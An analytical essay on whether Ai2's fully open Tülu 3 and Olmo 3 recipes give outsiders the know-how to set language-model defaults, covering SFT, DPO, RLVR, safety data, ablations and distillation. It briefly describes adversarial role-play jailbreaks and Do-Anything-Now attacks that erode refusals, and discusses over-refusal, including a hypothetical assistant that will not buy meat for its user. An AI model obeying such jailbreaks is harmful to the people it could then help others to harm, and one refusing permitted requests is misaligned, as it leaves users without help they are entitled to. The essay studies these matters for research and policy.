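# Fully open training recipes as a public source of post-training expertise

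## What open recipes are and why outside expertise matters

The company that trains a large language model, a program that produces text, also sets the model's defaults, meaning how it behaves when nobody has given it relevant instructions. Defaults include which requests the model refuses, which moral and political claims it endorses, and which questions it treats as contested. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, set the defaults for a large share of the world's users and keep much of their training procedure private. Some organisations publish theirs in full. One of the most prominent is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle. It released its Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025) models with the training data, the code and the recipe, meaning the ordered stages, data mixtures, settings and selection rules used to produce them.

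Releases of this kind matter to an argument about who should set the defaults. In its simplest form it runs:

1. Necessity: someone must set a model's defaults.
2. Know-how: only the developers of the most capable models know how to set them.
3. Conclusion: so those developers must decide what the defaults are.

According to this feasibility argument, the job falls to developers because no one else can do it. The argument doesn't depend on developers being wise or on anyone having chosen them for the job.

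It is hard to deny that every model must have some default, since even one that complies with every request has a very permissive default. Anthropic accepts this about Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its published account of the character it wants its Claude models to have: "once we decide to create Claude, even inaction is a kind of action".

Open recipes can supply know-how. If a university group can alter a published recipe and get a model whose values differ in the way the group intended, the premise is false, at least for models of that size. But the premise concerns only half of the problem. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, split the task of giving an AI system values into a technical problem (how to build norms into the system) and a normative one (which norms to build in). A recipe addresses the technical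 problem. On their account, the best-known training techniques also address the technical problem, whether a developer trains on many individual human judgements or on a written list of principles. Either technique can take its norms as easily from a panel of ethicists as from a vote.

Refuting Know-how would therefore leave open who has the right to decide. Political philosophers call the assumption that it would settle the matter the expert/boss fallacy. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the philosopher David Estlund objected to the inference that people who are right about what the law should be are entitled to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund argued that even if Catholics are right about what the laws should be, that does not make them legitimate rulers over everyone else, and the same is true of economists. Some further principle has to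 connect expertise with authority. Estlund proposed that a claim to expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, many of them mistaken, could accept the claim.

The feasibility argument is not quite this fallacy, because it doesn't require developers to claim that they know best. A developer could admit to having no special insight into politics or ethics and still say that the job falls to whoever can do it. Estlund's question has little force against that version until someone else can do the job too. Developers then need another ground for their claim, and superior judgement is the obvious candidate. Peter raises a different doubt in *Political Authority and Expertise*, that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise does not exist.

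Learning to train values into a model does not give a new laboratory a mandate to choose those values. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that private bodies that set rules for model behaviour may improve their procedures and still lack a credible link to any identifiable political community. This objection applies to nonprofit institutes as much as to companies.

One can also reject the step from Know-how to the conclusion without relying on open recipes, because people who cannot train a model may still decide how it should behave and leave the training to the company. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, observe that the value documents of Anthropic and OpenAI are in ordinary English, so a legislator's staffer could mark them up without consulting a technical expert. Outside expertise still matters because the documents take effect through training.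 As McMullan and Frazier describe, the documents influence the data a model trains on, the examples developers use for fine-tuning and the behaviour developers reward. An outsider who knows nothing of those steps cannot tell whether an amendment is achievable or what else it will change, and can judge whether the company carried it out only from the finished model's answers.

Outside ability also affects legitimacy in a second, less direct way. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an AI assistant that will not buy meat for its user. The refusal coerces the user only if they have no easy alternative, such as having another assistant place the order or going to the shop. One remedy for coercion is therefore to keep several differently aligned systems available for every purpose. Open recipes might supply such systems, but only if the results are good enough that people could switch to them.

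### From base model to assistant

Training begins by producing a base model. Developers take trillions of words and word fragments of text and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, also called weights) until it predicts well which fragment comes next. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with four more questions in the same style, because both patterns occur in its training text. It has no settled policy on refusals, but it already has tendencies from that text when the later stages of training begin.

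Post-training is everything after that point, and it turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, refuses some of them, reasons at length when needed and keeps to a certain tone. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes the common order that Ai2 used for the main Olmo 3 models: supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers written by people or other models. The model learns both the format of a conversation and its manners from these examples, so training on many polite refusals of dangerous requests tends to produce a model that refuses politely. Each example shows one acceptable answer but not how much worse another would have been.

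Preference training supplies that comparison. It uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method that trains on the pairs directly. Human raters or a model judge, a language model that scores answers, mark the better answer, and the trained model learns the standard they apply.

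In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each answer by checking, for instance, whether a sum is correct or a text stays within a word limit. No program can check in this way whether an answer about abortion is fair, so reinforcement learning on values generally needs scores from people or a model judge.

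Training choices at any of these stages can change what a model refuses, endorses, prioritises or treats as contested. This value-shaping is often hard to see. Steingrüber and Baum point out that when developers train on human feedback, the norms are only implicit, spread over many individual judgements, whereas a list of principles states them outright. To find out which norms a model learned from preference pairs, someone has to examine the pairs.

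Post-training is also cheaper than pretraining. Wolfe reports that pretraining, including its experiments, took more than 90 percent of the computing power used for Olmo 3. A public body with a modest budget can avoid that expense by starting from a base model that someone else has released, as Ai2 did when it built Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3 base models.

### What each kind of release allows

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on what the developer releases. A closed model runs on the developer's own computers, and outsiders send it requests and receive answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model fairly strictly, as one released with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments), a full account of its architecture, and enough code to compute the probability of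 every possible next fragment. A fully open release adds the training data, the training code and the recipe, and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at points during training.

| Release | An outsider can inspect | An outsider can repeat | An outsider can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | The model's answers, and whatever else the developer publishes | Tests of behaviour, while the developer keeps that version running | The instructions in a request; sometimes further training on the developer's terms |
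| Open-weight | The parameters, the architecture and the full output probabilities | Tests of behaviour on an unchanging copy, but none of the original training | The finished model, through further training on new data |
| Fully open | All of that, plus the training data, code, settings and usually checkpoints | Any stage of training, given enough computing power | Any stage: take out part of the data, run the stage again and compare |

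Closed models are poorly suited to research on values. If a closed model's answers on euthanasia change from one month to the next, a researcher cannot tell whether the company retrained the model, edited its hidden instructions or added a filter. Providers often publish supplementary information, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that this generally does not resolve the problems closed models pose for reliable inference.

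Open weights remove much of that uncertainty, and they let an outsider change a model's values by training it further. But they do not show how the model acquired its existing values. Wolfe calls weights a "shallow snapshot" of the training process. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a proposal for grading releases by their completeness, notes that developers usually withhold both the pretraining data and the human feedback data collected from chatbots. The missing feedback data hampers the study of values, since human feedback is one of the main places where the norms are found. With a fully open release, a researcher can delete a set of refusals from the data, repeat the training stage and compare the results. Such an experiment, which removes or changes one part of a recipe to measure its effect, is called an ablation.

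The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, notes that people often call publicly released models "open source" when "open-weight" would be more accurate, because the developers have withheld the code and datasets. Openness is also a matter of degree. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build Ai2's models and advocates open development, gives NVIDIA's Nemotron models as the prime example of an in-between case, because NVIDIA has released a good amount of their training data but not all of it. Even specialists classify the same model differently. Lambert lists OpenAI's gpt-oss as open-weight, while *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists it as "partially open".

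The last of these works also records a dispute over whether open-source AI must include its training data. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition requires "sufficiently detailed data information" but not the complete training data. A description may be enough for many uses, but it is a weak substitute for the data when studying value-shaping, because a sentence such as "we collected preference pairs on sensitive topics" leaves out which answers were preferred.

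How much of a model's recipe is released is separate from what its licence permits. BLOOM, a 2022 model from the BigScience research collaboration, came with weights, data and code, but its licence restricts how people may use it. Lambert notes that Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models allow the company to restrict use remotely, which a court or a health service might reasonably find unacceptable.

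### Three meanings of expertise

"Only developers know how" can mean that only they know which methods exist, that only they know which choice changes which value, or that only they can carry out a recipe on a large model. An outsider may have one of these kinds of expertise and lack the others. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of disputes in which one side needs information that an AI company holds, identifies seven gaps between developers and outsiders. These include gaps in access to the model, the data, the documentation of design decisions, the logs of a system in use, computing power and the tooling developers have built for themselves. Publishing a recipe closes some of these gaps but not others.

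Knowing which methods exist is the easiest kind of expertise to pass on in writing. A release would be evidence that outsiders know the methods in an open recipe if it were complete enough for an independent team to list every stage, dataset and selection rule, run the code, and get roughly the same model. Establishing that outsiders also know how companies train frontier models, the most capable of their time, would require finding substantially the same methods in what those companies disclose about their training. If a company has an unpublished technique with a large effect on values, the Know-how premise still holds to that extent.

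A complete recipe can lack causal knowledge, meaning knowledge of which training choices change which of a model's values. For example, Ai2 or anyone else might publish a dataset of refusals without knowing whether removing it would affect only questions about weapons or medical questions too. The evidence has to come from ablations that start from the same model, change one thing, and measure refusals or moral judgements on questions absent from the training data. Researchers should also report side effects and repeat the runs often enough to rule out chance. The evidence is stronger still if they correctly predict what a change will do in a model of another size or from another family. High scores on general benchmarks are almost no evidence of causal knowledge, since a recipe can produce a model that excels at mathematics without anyone having examined its values. A regulator who wants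 to write rules about training, or audit a company's compliance with them, needs this causal knowledge far more than the ability to train a large model.

A public body that wants to run its own system in place of a company's needs computing power, engineers, data and money to carry out a recipe on a large model. The convincing evidence that it can do this would be an institution outside the frontier companies that stated which values it was aiming for, then trained a large model and measured it against those aims. Post-training a small model would show less than post-training one near the size of the frontier models. If the institution trained on answers generated by a company's model, its own model may have picked up some of that company's values, which would make the institution less independent than it looks. It also matters whether the institution can repeat the work after the original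 staff have left and users have found faults that no test anticipated. Companies find such faults partly in their logs of real conversations, which no recipe contains.

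## What the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 releases disclose

Tülu 3, released in November 2024, covers only post-training. Ai2 first applied it to the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and later to the 405-billion version. OLMo 2 followed, and Ai2 post-trained its largest model with a revision called Tülu 3.1, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, Ai2 trained its own base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and then post-trained them. Ai2 (2025) describes the Olmo 3 release as the "complete model flow", from data to deployment. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades releases independently, lists Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, weights and training code as public.

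Tülu 3 came first, and its models are far behind current ones, but researchers elsewhere still train on its data. For example, the main models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) all learned refusal from Tülu 3's safety examples.

### Choosing prompts and removing test questions

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) first listed the skills they wanted the model to have, including mathematics, coding, following precise instructions and safety, and chose tests for each. They then collected prompts, the requests a model learns to respond to. Many came from public datasets such as WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. The team generated others by asking a language model to write a problem that a particular invented person might pose, which keeps thousands of synthetic prompts from looking alike.

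The choice of prompts already affects a model's values. The Tülu 3 team sorted its prompts into categories such as mathematics, coding, multilingual text and safety, but had no category for moral or political questions. If Tülu 3 learned in post-training how to answer a question about abortion, it probably learned from conversations that were scattered through the general chat data and not collected for that purpose.

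The team next decontaminated the training data by removing test questions, because a model trained on them can score well without having the skill being tested. The team looked for runs of eight tokens (the word fragments a model processes) that appeared in both a training prompt and a test question. The two matched if such runs covered more than half of the test question. The team considered a training set contaminated if it matched more than 2 percent of a test's questions. It then removed either the whole set or only the matching examples, depending on which test was affected and how important the data was for training. Several popular public datasets overlapped with common tests, including safety tests.

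### Teaching refusals by example

The SFT mixture has 939,344 examples. Mathematics makes up about 36 percent of them, coding 15 percent and safety 12 percent. The safety examples come from three existing datasets:

- WildJailbreak (50,000 examples) contains harmful and harmless requests, each kind in a direct form and in an adversarial form, where the request is wrapped in a story or role-play of the sort people use to get around a model's refusals.
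- WildGuardMix (50,000 examples) has a similar structure. As described in *WildGuard* (2024), its training part covers direct and adversarial prompts across harmful and benign scenarios, with varied refusals and varied compliant answers.
- CoCoNot (10,983 examples) covers requests that a model should not simply carry out, whether or not they are dangerous. Some rest on a false assumption, some have no determinate answer, and some treat the model as if it were a person.

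The harmless prompts are meant to prevent over-refusal. A model that sees only refusals in its safety data can learn a crude rule, such as refusing any request that mentions killing. Contrastive prompts look like dangerous requests but deserve an answer, so the crude rule fails on them during training, and the model has to learn something closer to the actual difference between harmful and harmless requests.

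SFT teaches a model to refuse through examples. Suppose one of WildJailbreak's harmful requests asks for an email impersonating a bank in order to steal passwords. The dataset pairs the request with a refusal, and training raises the probability of each successive token of that refusal. The procedure contains no rule about fraud, so the model learns only that refusals follow requests of this kind. To test whether it would also refuse requests it hadn't seen, the team gave it prompts from HarmBench, a public test set of harmful requests, and used a classifier model, WildGuard, to label each response as a refusal or not. After SFT, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 98.4 out of 100.

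A model that refused everything would do even better on that test, so the team also used XSTest. It mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). The model scored 90.4 on XSTest after SFT.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, provides separate evidence that the safety data can teach a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. An older 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model was trained on a general mixture with the refusals removed, plus all of WildJailbreak. It then complied with 1.7 percent of adversarial harmful requests and refused 1.6 percent of adversarial harmless ones. The test prompts came from the same dataset family as the training data, so the figures are better evidence of how well the model learned the pattern than of how it would handle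 a new style of attack.

Lambert and colleagues ran the ablation that matters most for values. They left out all the safety data, repeated SFT on the 8-billion model and compared the results:

| SFT mixture | Safety | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 93.1 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 |
| Without safety data | 74.7 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 12.4 |
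| Without WildChat | 95.2 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 |

Without the safety data, the safety score fell by 18.4 points. The average of the other eleven tests fell by only about half a point, which is too little to treat as an effect. The team concluded that safety data was largely independent of the rest of the mixture, and found that contrastive prompts like those in CoCoNot helped reduce over-refusal. At this scale, an institution that wants to write its own refusal policy can apparently replace the safety examples without harming the model's mathematical ability.

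The model trained without dedicated safety examples still scored 74.7 and behaved acceptably on most of the safety tests, so its refusals must have come partly from the Llama base model or from answers in the general data. Removing WildChat's ordinary conversations raised the safety score by two points, although nobody had included them to influence refusals. An outsider who edits only the examples labelled "safety" will therefore miss some of what determines a model's refusals. The ablation also removes all the safety data at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one kind of refusal.

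The recipe has much less data on the model's identity, with 240 examples. The team wrote 24 prompts about the model, such as questions about who made it, and repeated each ten times with a handwritten answer. They also filtered out answers that mentioned other models or their developers, because these might lead the model to introduce itself under another company's name. The recipe has no comparable set of instructions for tone.

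### How Tülu 3 ranks answers

In the preference stage, Lambert and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt from a pool of models that included their own SFT model. A judge model rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The researchers took the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on roughly 270,000 such pairs.

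The four criteria are the closest thing in Tülu 3 to a written statement of values, and they do not include avoiding harm. For example, a user might make a borderline request for details of how a historical poison worked. The judge might give a full answer 5 for helpfulness, 5 for following the instruction, and 4 each for honesty and truthfulness, an average of 4.5. It might give a polite refusal 2, 1, 5 and 5, an average of 3.25. Training would then push the model towards answering. Another judge might well score the refusal higher, but the criteria include no instruction to do so.

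DPO turns each pair into a number, the loss, which training reduces:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(c|x) / π₀(c|x) ) − log( π(r|x) / π₀(r|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, c the preferred (or "chosen") answer and r the rejected one. π(c|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to c, and π₀(c|x) is the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage assigns to it. The logarithm of their ratio, the log-ratio, is positive if the answer has become more likely since the stage began and negative if it has become less likely. The setting β scales the difference between the log-ratios for c and r. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and all logarithms are natural.

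Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of 2 (about 7.4 times as likely as before), and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −1 (about 0.37 times as likely). The difference is 3, and multiplying it by β gives a margin of 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is about 0.55. The loss was 0.69 at the start of the stage, when both log-ratios were zero, so the model has made some progress. If the difference were −3 instead, the loss would be about 0.85.

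The formula doesn't include the reason for a preference, so it works the same way whether the preferred answer is kinder, more accurate, more conservative or just longer. Length was a problem in practice because a model can drift towards long answers when the preferred answers tend to be long. Lambert and colleagues therefore chose a length-normalised version, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its answer. They set β to 5 in that version because log-ratios per token are much smaller.

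### Rewards that a program can check

The last stage, RLVR, used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 7,500 competition problems from a dataset called MATH, and 14,973 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Training maximises

E[ v(x, y) ] − β × KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

where y is an answer that the model itself generates to the prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The reward v(x, y) is 10 if the checking program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. π is again the model in training, while π₀ is now a frozen copy of the model that came out of DPO. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have moved apart. It is the average log-ratio between them over answers that the new model generates. β sets the price of moving. With β at 0.05, a correct answer with a log-ratio of 4 is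 worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8.

Every reward in this stage concerns mathematics or formatting, but the KL term still matters for values because it penalises drift from the model's earlier behaviour, including its refusals. The penalty reduces this drift but does not rule it out, and no prompt in the stage rewards a good refusal.

### Safety scores and held-out tests

Lambert and colleagues divided their tests into a development set, which they checked while building the recipe, and an unseen set, which they kept for the end. The finished models satisfied more than 80 percent of the prompts in IFEval, the development test for following precise instructions, but fewer than 30 percent in a new, unseen test with other kinds of constraints. The unseen test showed that much of the models' apparent general ability to follow instructions was familiarity with particular constraints.

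All six safety tests were in the development set and none were in the unseen set, so the team could see how each decision affected safety scores while it worked. Two of the six also come from the same dataset families as the training examples, and WildGuard, which scored the responses, was trained on WildGuardMix. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but instruction-following scores fell by more than 50 points on an unseen test, and the paper doesn't show how much safety scores would have fallen.

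On the tests it did use, the team reported a steady decline after SFT:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

Between SFT and the final 8-billion-parameter model, the score on Do-Anything-Now, a set of role-play attacks, fell from 88.3 to 62.0, and the HarmBench score fell from 98.4 to 94.7. The score on XSTest, which also penalises unnecessary refusals, rose from 90.4 to 93.3. The later stages therefore made the model easier to trick but apparently better at telling alarming wording from real danger. The preference criteria are a plausible cause of both changes, since they reward helpfulness and do not include harm, but the team did not run an ablation to isolate their effect.

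DPO raised the same model's score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares chat answers, from 12.4 to 33.5. Lambert and colleagues compared candidate mixtures largely by their average over twelve development tests. In an unweighted average, a six-point loss on safety lowers the result by half a point, while a 21-point gain on chat raises it by nearly two. Choosing mixtures this way is a value judgment about how much safety to trade for chat performance, though it looks like a routine calculation. A hospital or a school would probably choose a different trade-off, and can do so because the recipe is public.

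Even after the decline, the finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.5 on safety, compared with 75.2 for Meta's assistant built from the same base model. The ten-point gap overstates the difference because Meta had not tuned its model to these tests. It is still good evidence that in 2024 a nonprofit institute could post-train a small model to refuse harmful requests about as well as a large company could.

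### What Olmo 3 kept and changed

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the order of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning but produced two main kinds of assistant. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and the team built it to be brief and to call external tools.

Olmo 3 also made the boundary between base model and assistant less clear. Ai2 put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining, a late phase of base-model training, to prepare the model for post-training. Some of the model's habits as an assistant may therefore predate post-training, so a researcher tracing their origin has to search both the base-model data and the post-training data. Researchers can do this with Olmo 3 because Ai2 released both.

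For safety, the team reused Tülu 3's prompts but had another model write new answers with reasoning. The SFT data grew around them:

| Category | Tülu 3 SFT | Olmo 3 Think SFT (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 146,612 (15.6%) | 448,769 (19.8%) |
| Mathematics and science problems | 334,252 (35.6%) | 956,835 (42.2%) |
| Coding | 142,275 (15.1%) | 669,354 (29.5%) |
| Safety | 110,983 (11.8%) | 89,642 (4.0%) |
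| Multilingual | 100,000 (10.6%) | 98,597 (4.3%) |
| Other, including identity | 105,222 (11.2%) | 5,271 (0.2%) |
| Total | 939,344 | 2,268,468 |

Adding so much mathematics and code cut the share of safety examples by two thirds, though their number fell only a little. Ettinger and colleagues don't present this as a decision about safety.

The Olmo 3 team tested each category of data separately. Starting from an internal OLMo 2 checkpoint and 100,000 reasoning examples, they added up to 100,000 examples of one kind and measured the change. Safety data raised the average over nine tests from 39.2 to 40.9. Most of the gain came from the chat test, which rose from 19.0 to 33.0, and the test of following precise instructions, which rose from 35.7 to 40.9. One coding test fell from 35.4 to 31.7, and a graduate-level science test fell from 31.0 to 30.1. The chat gain probably has little to do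 with safety as such. The starting mixture consisted of reasoning problems, so any conversational examples would help, and adding WildChat and OpenAssistant conversations raised the chat score even more, to 38.5.

None of the nine tests in that comparison measures safety. The experiment shows how safety data affects performance on other tasks, but not how much each additional thousand refusals improves safety.

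The team increased the number of identity prompts slightly, to 290, and made the filters more elaborate. It removed examples that mentioned other developers or their models' cut-off dates, along with reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". It also cut back on topics irrelevant to the model, such as requests to generate images and excess basic greetings. Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, it filtered out answers in which the model identified itself as something other than Olmo.

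The largest change for values was in the preference stage. Ettinger and colleagues note that earlier work had treated preference training mainly as a way to fit a model to human values and preferences. They used it to improve reasoning. For Think, they dropped the judge and its four criteria. Instead, for each of 200,000 prompts, they took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters. This method, called delta learning, is based on the idea that a model learns more from a consistent difference in quality between two answers than from the quality of either one.

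Always preferring the larger model's answer works well for mathematics, where the larger model is usually right more often. But 11,881 of the prompts came from the safety datasets. The rule involves no judgement about which answer is better, so a pair built from a malware request teaches refusal if only the larger model refuses, and compliance if only the smaller one does. The team filtered the preferred answers by topic and identity but left the rejected answers unfiltered, because it believed even a faulty one could supply a useful contrast.

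Olmo 3 Instruct combines delta-learning pairs with pairs ranked by a model judge. The team added multi-turn conversations and adjusted answer lengths so that training would favour concise answers. This is one of the few places where either recipe includes both a goal for tone and the method used to achieve it.

The reinforcement learning stage of Think uses about 100,000 prompts covering mathematics, coding, following precise instructions and general chat. Programs check the answers where they can, and a model judge scores the chat. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25. The correct answers then get an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25, so training makes the correct answers more likely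 and the others less likely. When all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the team discards the group.

Ettinger and colleagues also removed the KL term, which had kept Tülu 3 close to its earlier behaviour. The 7-billion-parameter Think model's safety score still rose, from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 at the end, although refusals might have been expected to erode faster without the KL term and with safety absent from the four domains. The two reports used different evaluation suites, so their score levels can't be compared, but safety moved in the opposite direction in Tülu 3. No ablation explains the improvement. Perhaps the judge favoured sensible refusals in general chat, or a model that reasons more reliably also recognises more attacks.

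In Tülu 3, preference training and reinforcement learning weakened refusals. An outsider who expected the same result in Olmo 3 would have been wrong, even with access to both recipes.

### Methods that failed

Companies that sell models seldom publish their unsuccessful experiments, so this part of the reports is unusually useful. Without it, someone copying a successful recipe would have to spend money finding out for themselves what doesn't work.

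Lambert and colleagues give a section to methods that did not work well enough to keep. One was online DPO, in which the model generates new answers throughout training and a separate reward model, trained to predict preferences, ranks them. In their mathematics trials, it improved GSM8K results little or not at all and made MATH results worse. Another was rejection sampling, which generates many answers, keeps the best according to a judge or reward model, and uses them for further SFT. The gains were small for the computing it required.

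The releases also report smaller failures. Synthetic preference pairs built around invented personas helped the model follow precise instructions but didn't help with mathematics or code. Adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward gave worse results than using the verifiable reward alone. A low β in RLVR let the model move further from its starting point, which could lower its average test score. This last finding is relevant to training a model's values, because a public body that rewards one measurable behaviour very strongly may damage others it isn't measuring.

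Ettinger and colleagues report that, after SFT, training Olmo 3 further to imitate reasoning traces from Qwen 3 32B "outright hurts" performance. The same traces helped only when paired with worse ones for DPO. More preference data did not always help either, and they had to stop training early to get the best model. The older procedure of having a judge rank answers from many models also suited Olmo 3 Think poorly, because too few models made their reasoning available to supply a varied pool.

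Almost all of these results concern capabilities. Neither team gives a comparable account of failed attempts to change what a model refuses or how it handles contested questions, possibly because they made few. A government laboratory that wanted to change how a model answers questions about assisted dying, for example, would learn from these reports which algorithms to avoid, but not which attempts at that kind of change had failed.

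### Decisions the documents do not explain

The Tülu 3 release includes every refusal the model learned from, but not the reasons for them. Lambert and colleagues took the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests from existing datasets, and they do not argue for where it falls. Part of that line comes from GPT-4, which labelled the training portion of one of these datasets, WildGuardMix, for harm, while people labelled the test portion, according to *Trust The Typical* (2026), which uses the dataset as a test. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, by contrast, gives reasons for many of its positions but does not come with the data used to put them into practice.

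Olmo 3's filter for "Chinese political values" is the clearest example of an unexplained choice. This explicitly political decision appears in a list that also covers repetition and unclear licences. Ettinger and colleagues presumably wanted to keep positions typical of Chinese models out of a model that had learned from those models' reasoning. The list contains no definition of these values and no explanation of why the team didn't filter for anyone else's. Since the filtered data is public, a critic can at least examine what remained, and could retrain the model on a different selection.

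The documents also don't show who made such decisions. Both reports have long author lists, mark the core contributors and set out who contributed what. This credits the research fairly, but it doesn't record whether anyone disagreed about a refusal or who settled the disagreement. Lambert and colleagues describe no consultation with people outside the team on what the model should refuse. A public institution that adopted the recipe unchanged would also adopt these choices, without a rationale to present to the people affected.

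Discarded runs are the other large omission. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings and selected the best checkpoints, partly by test scores and partly through "vibe-tests", a set of questions whose answers they judged by impression. Their description of the stages doesn't say what counted as a good answer. Two candidates with the same scores could have differed in how bluntly they refused or how readily they took sides, and the vibe-tests are where someone would have noticed. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, the release announcement in Lambert's newsletter, promises the full data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, which together let an outsider trace how the finished model was made. An outsider would also need the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them to learn which values the team turned down.

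## How open recipes rely on other developers' models

Ai2 published the answers it used to train Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but other developers' models generated most of them. Researchers call a model used this way a teacher model, and they call training on its output distillation.

A critic could say that this is only copying. OpenAI decided which requests GPT-4o should refuse and worked out how to train it to refuse them. When Ai2 trains Tülu 3 on GPT-4o's answers, the model picks up some of the same judgements, but Ai2 doesn't find out why OpenAI made them, what alternatives it rejected or how it trained them into GPT-4o. If a university learns nothing more from an open recipe, it has learned how to reproduce a company's values but not how to set its own, and the Know-how premise still holds.

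The objection matters little for mathematics, where a program can check an answer whatever its source. It matters most for refusals, tone and contested questions, where the teacher model's answer is itself the standard the new model learns.

### Who wrote and rated the answers

For Tülu 3's SFT data, Lambert and colleagues generally kept an existing answer if a person or a frontier model had written it. If a prompt had no answer, or only one from a weaker model, GPT-4o wrote a new one. The answers in WildGuardMix, which makes up nearly half of the safety data, came from a weaker model, so GPT-4o wrote many of the refusals Tülu 3 was trained on. Volunteers and hired annotators wrote the 16,632 examples from Open Assistant and No Robots, which make up less than 2 percent of the mixture. GPT-4o also rated the answers in the preference data.

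For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues turned mainly to two Chinese developers, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen and QwQ models) and DeepSeek.

| Material | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| New mathematics answers | GPT-4o | QwQ-32B |
| New code answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | QwQ-32B |
| General chat answers | GPT-4 (WildChat); people (Open Assistant, No Robots) | DeepSeek R1 |
| Safety answers | GPT-4o, where the existing answer came from a weaker model | DeepSeek R1 |
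| Preference pairs | Answers from a pool of models, rated by GPT-4o | Qwen 3 32B preferred to Qwen 3 0.6B |
| Chat scores in reinforcement learning | None | Qwen 3 32B |

In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a June 2026 conversation with a colleague from the Olmo 3 team, Lambert described the model's SFT data as "largely Qwen and DeepSeek". He thinks this also explains why DPO helped Olmo 3 when many frontier developers had dropped it. The Qwen and DeepSeek answers were unlike anything the base model would have written, so imitating them left small flaws, which DPO corrected. Frontier developers distil too, but often from specialist models they trained themselves.

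For open-ended chat (the last row of the table), Qwen 3 32B scored each answer between 0 and 1 without a reference answer. Some of the prompts came from a newer WildChat collection that, according to Ettinger and colleagues, includes political debates. If any of those prompts survived the filtering, Qwen's scores served as the reward for answers about politics.

### Delta learning

Ai2 took the rule for Olmo 3's preference pairs, that the larger model's answer always wins, from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The method has four steps:

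1. Take a model that has been through SFT, and a set of prompts.
2. Have a second model answer every prompt, and mark its answers as preferred.
3. Have a smaller model from the second model's family answer the same prompts, and mark its answers as rejected.
4. Train the first model on the pairs with DPO.

Size stands in for quality, and it is enough for the larger model to be better on average.

The hypothesis is that if the preferred answer to a prompt is better than the rejected one, DPO can raise the quality of a model's answers above that of the preferred answer. This can happen even when the preferred answer is no better than what the model already writes, so that imitating it would be useless or harmful. The difference in quality between the two answers, or delta, provides a direction for improvement, and the model can keep improving in that direction beyond the quality of the preferred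 answer.

Geng and colleagues tested this first with a measure of "quality" that they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways:

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
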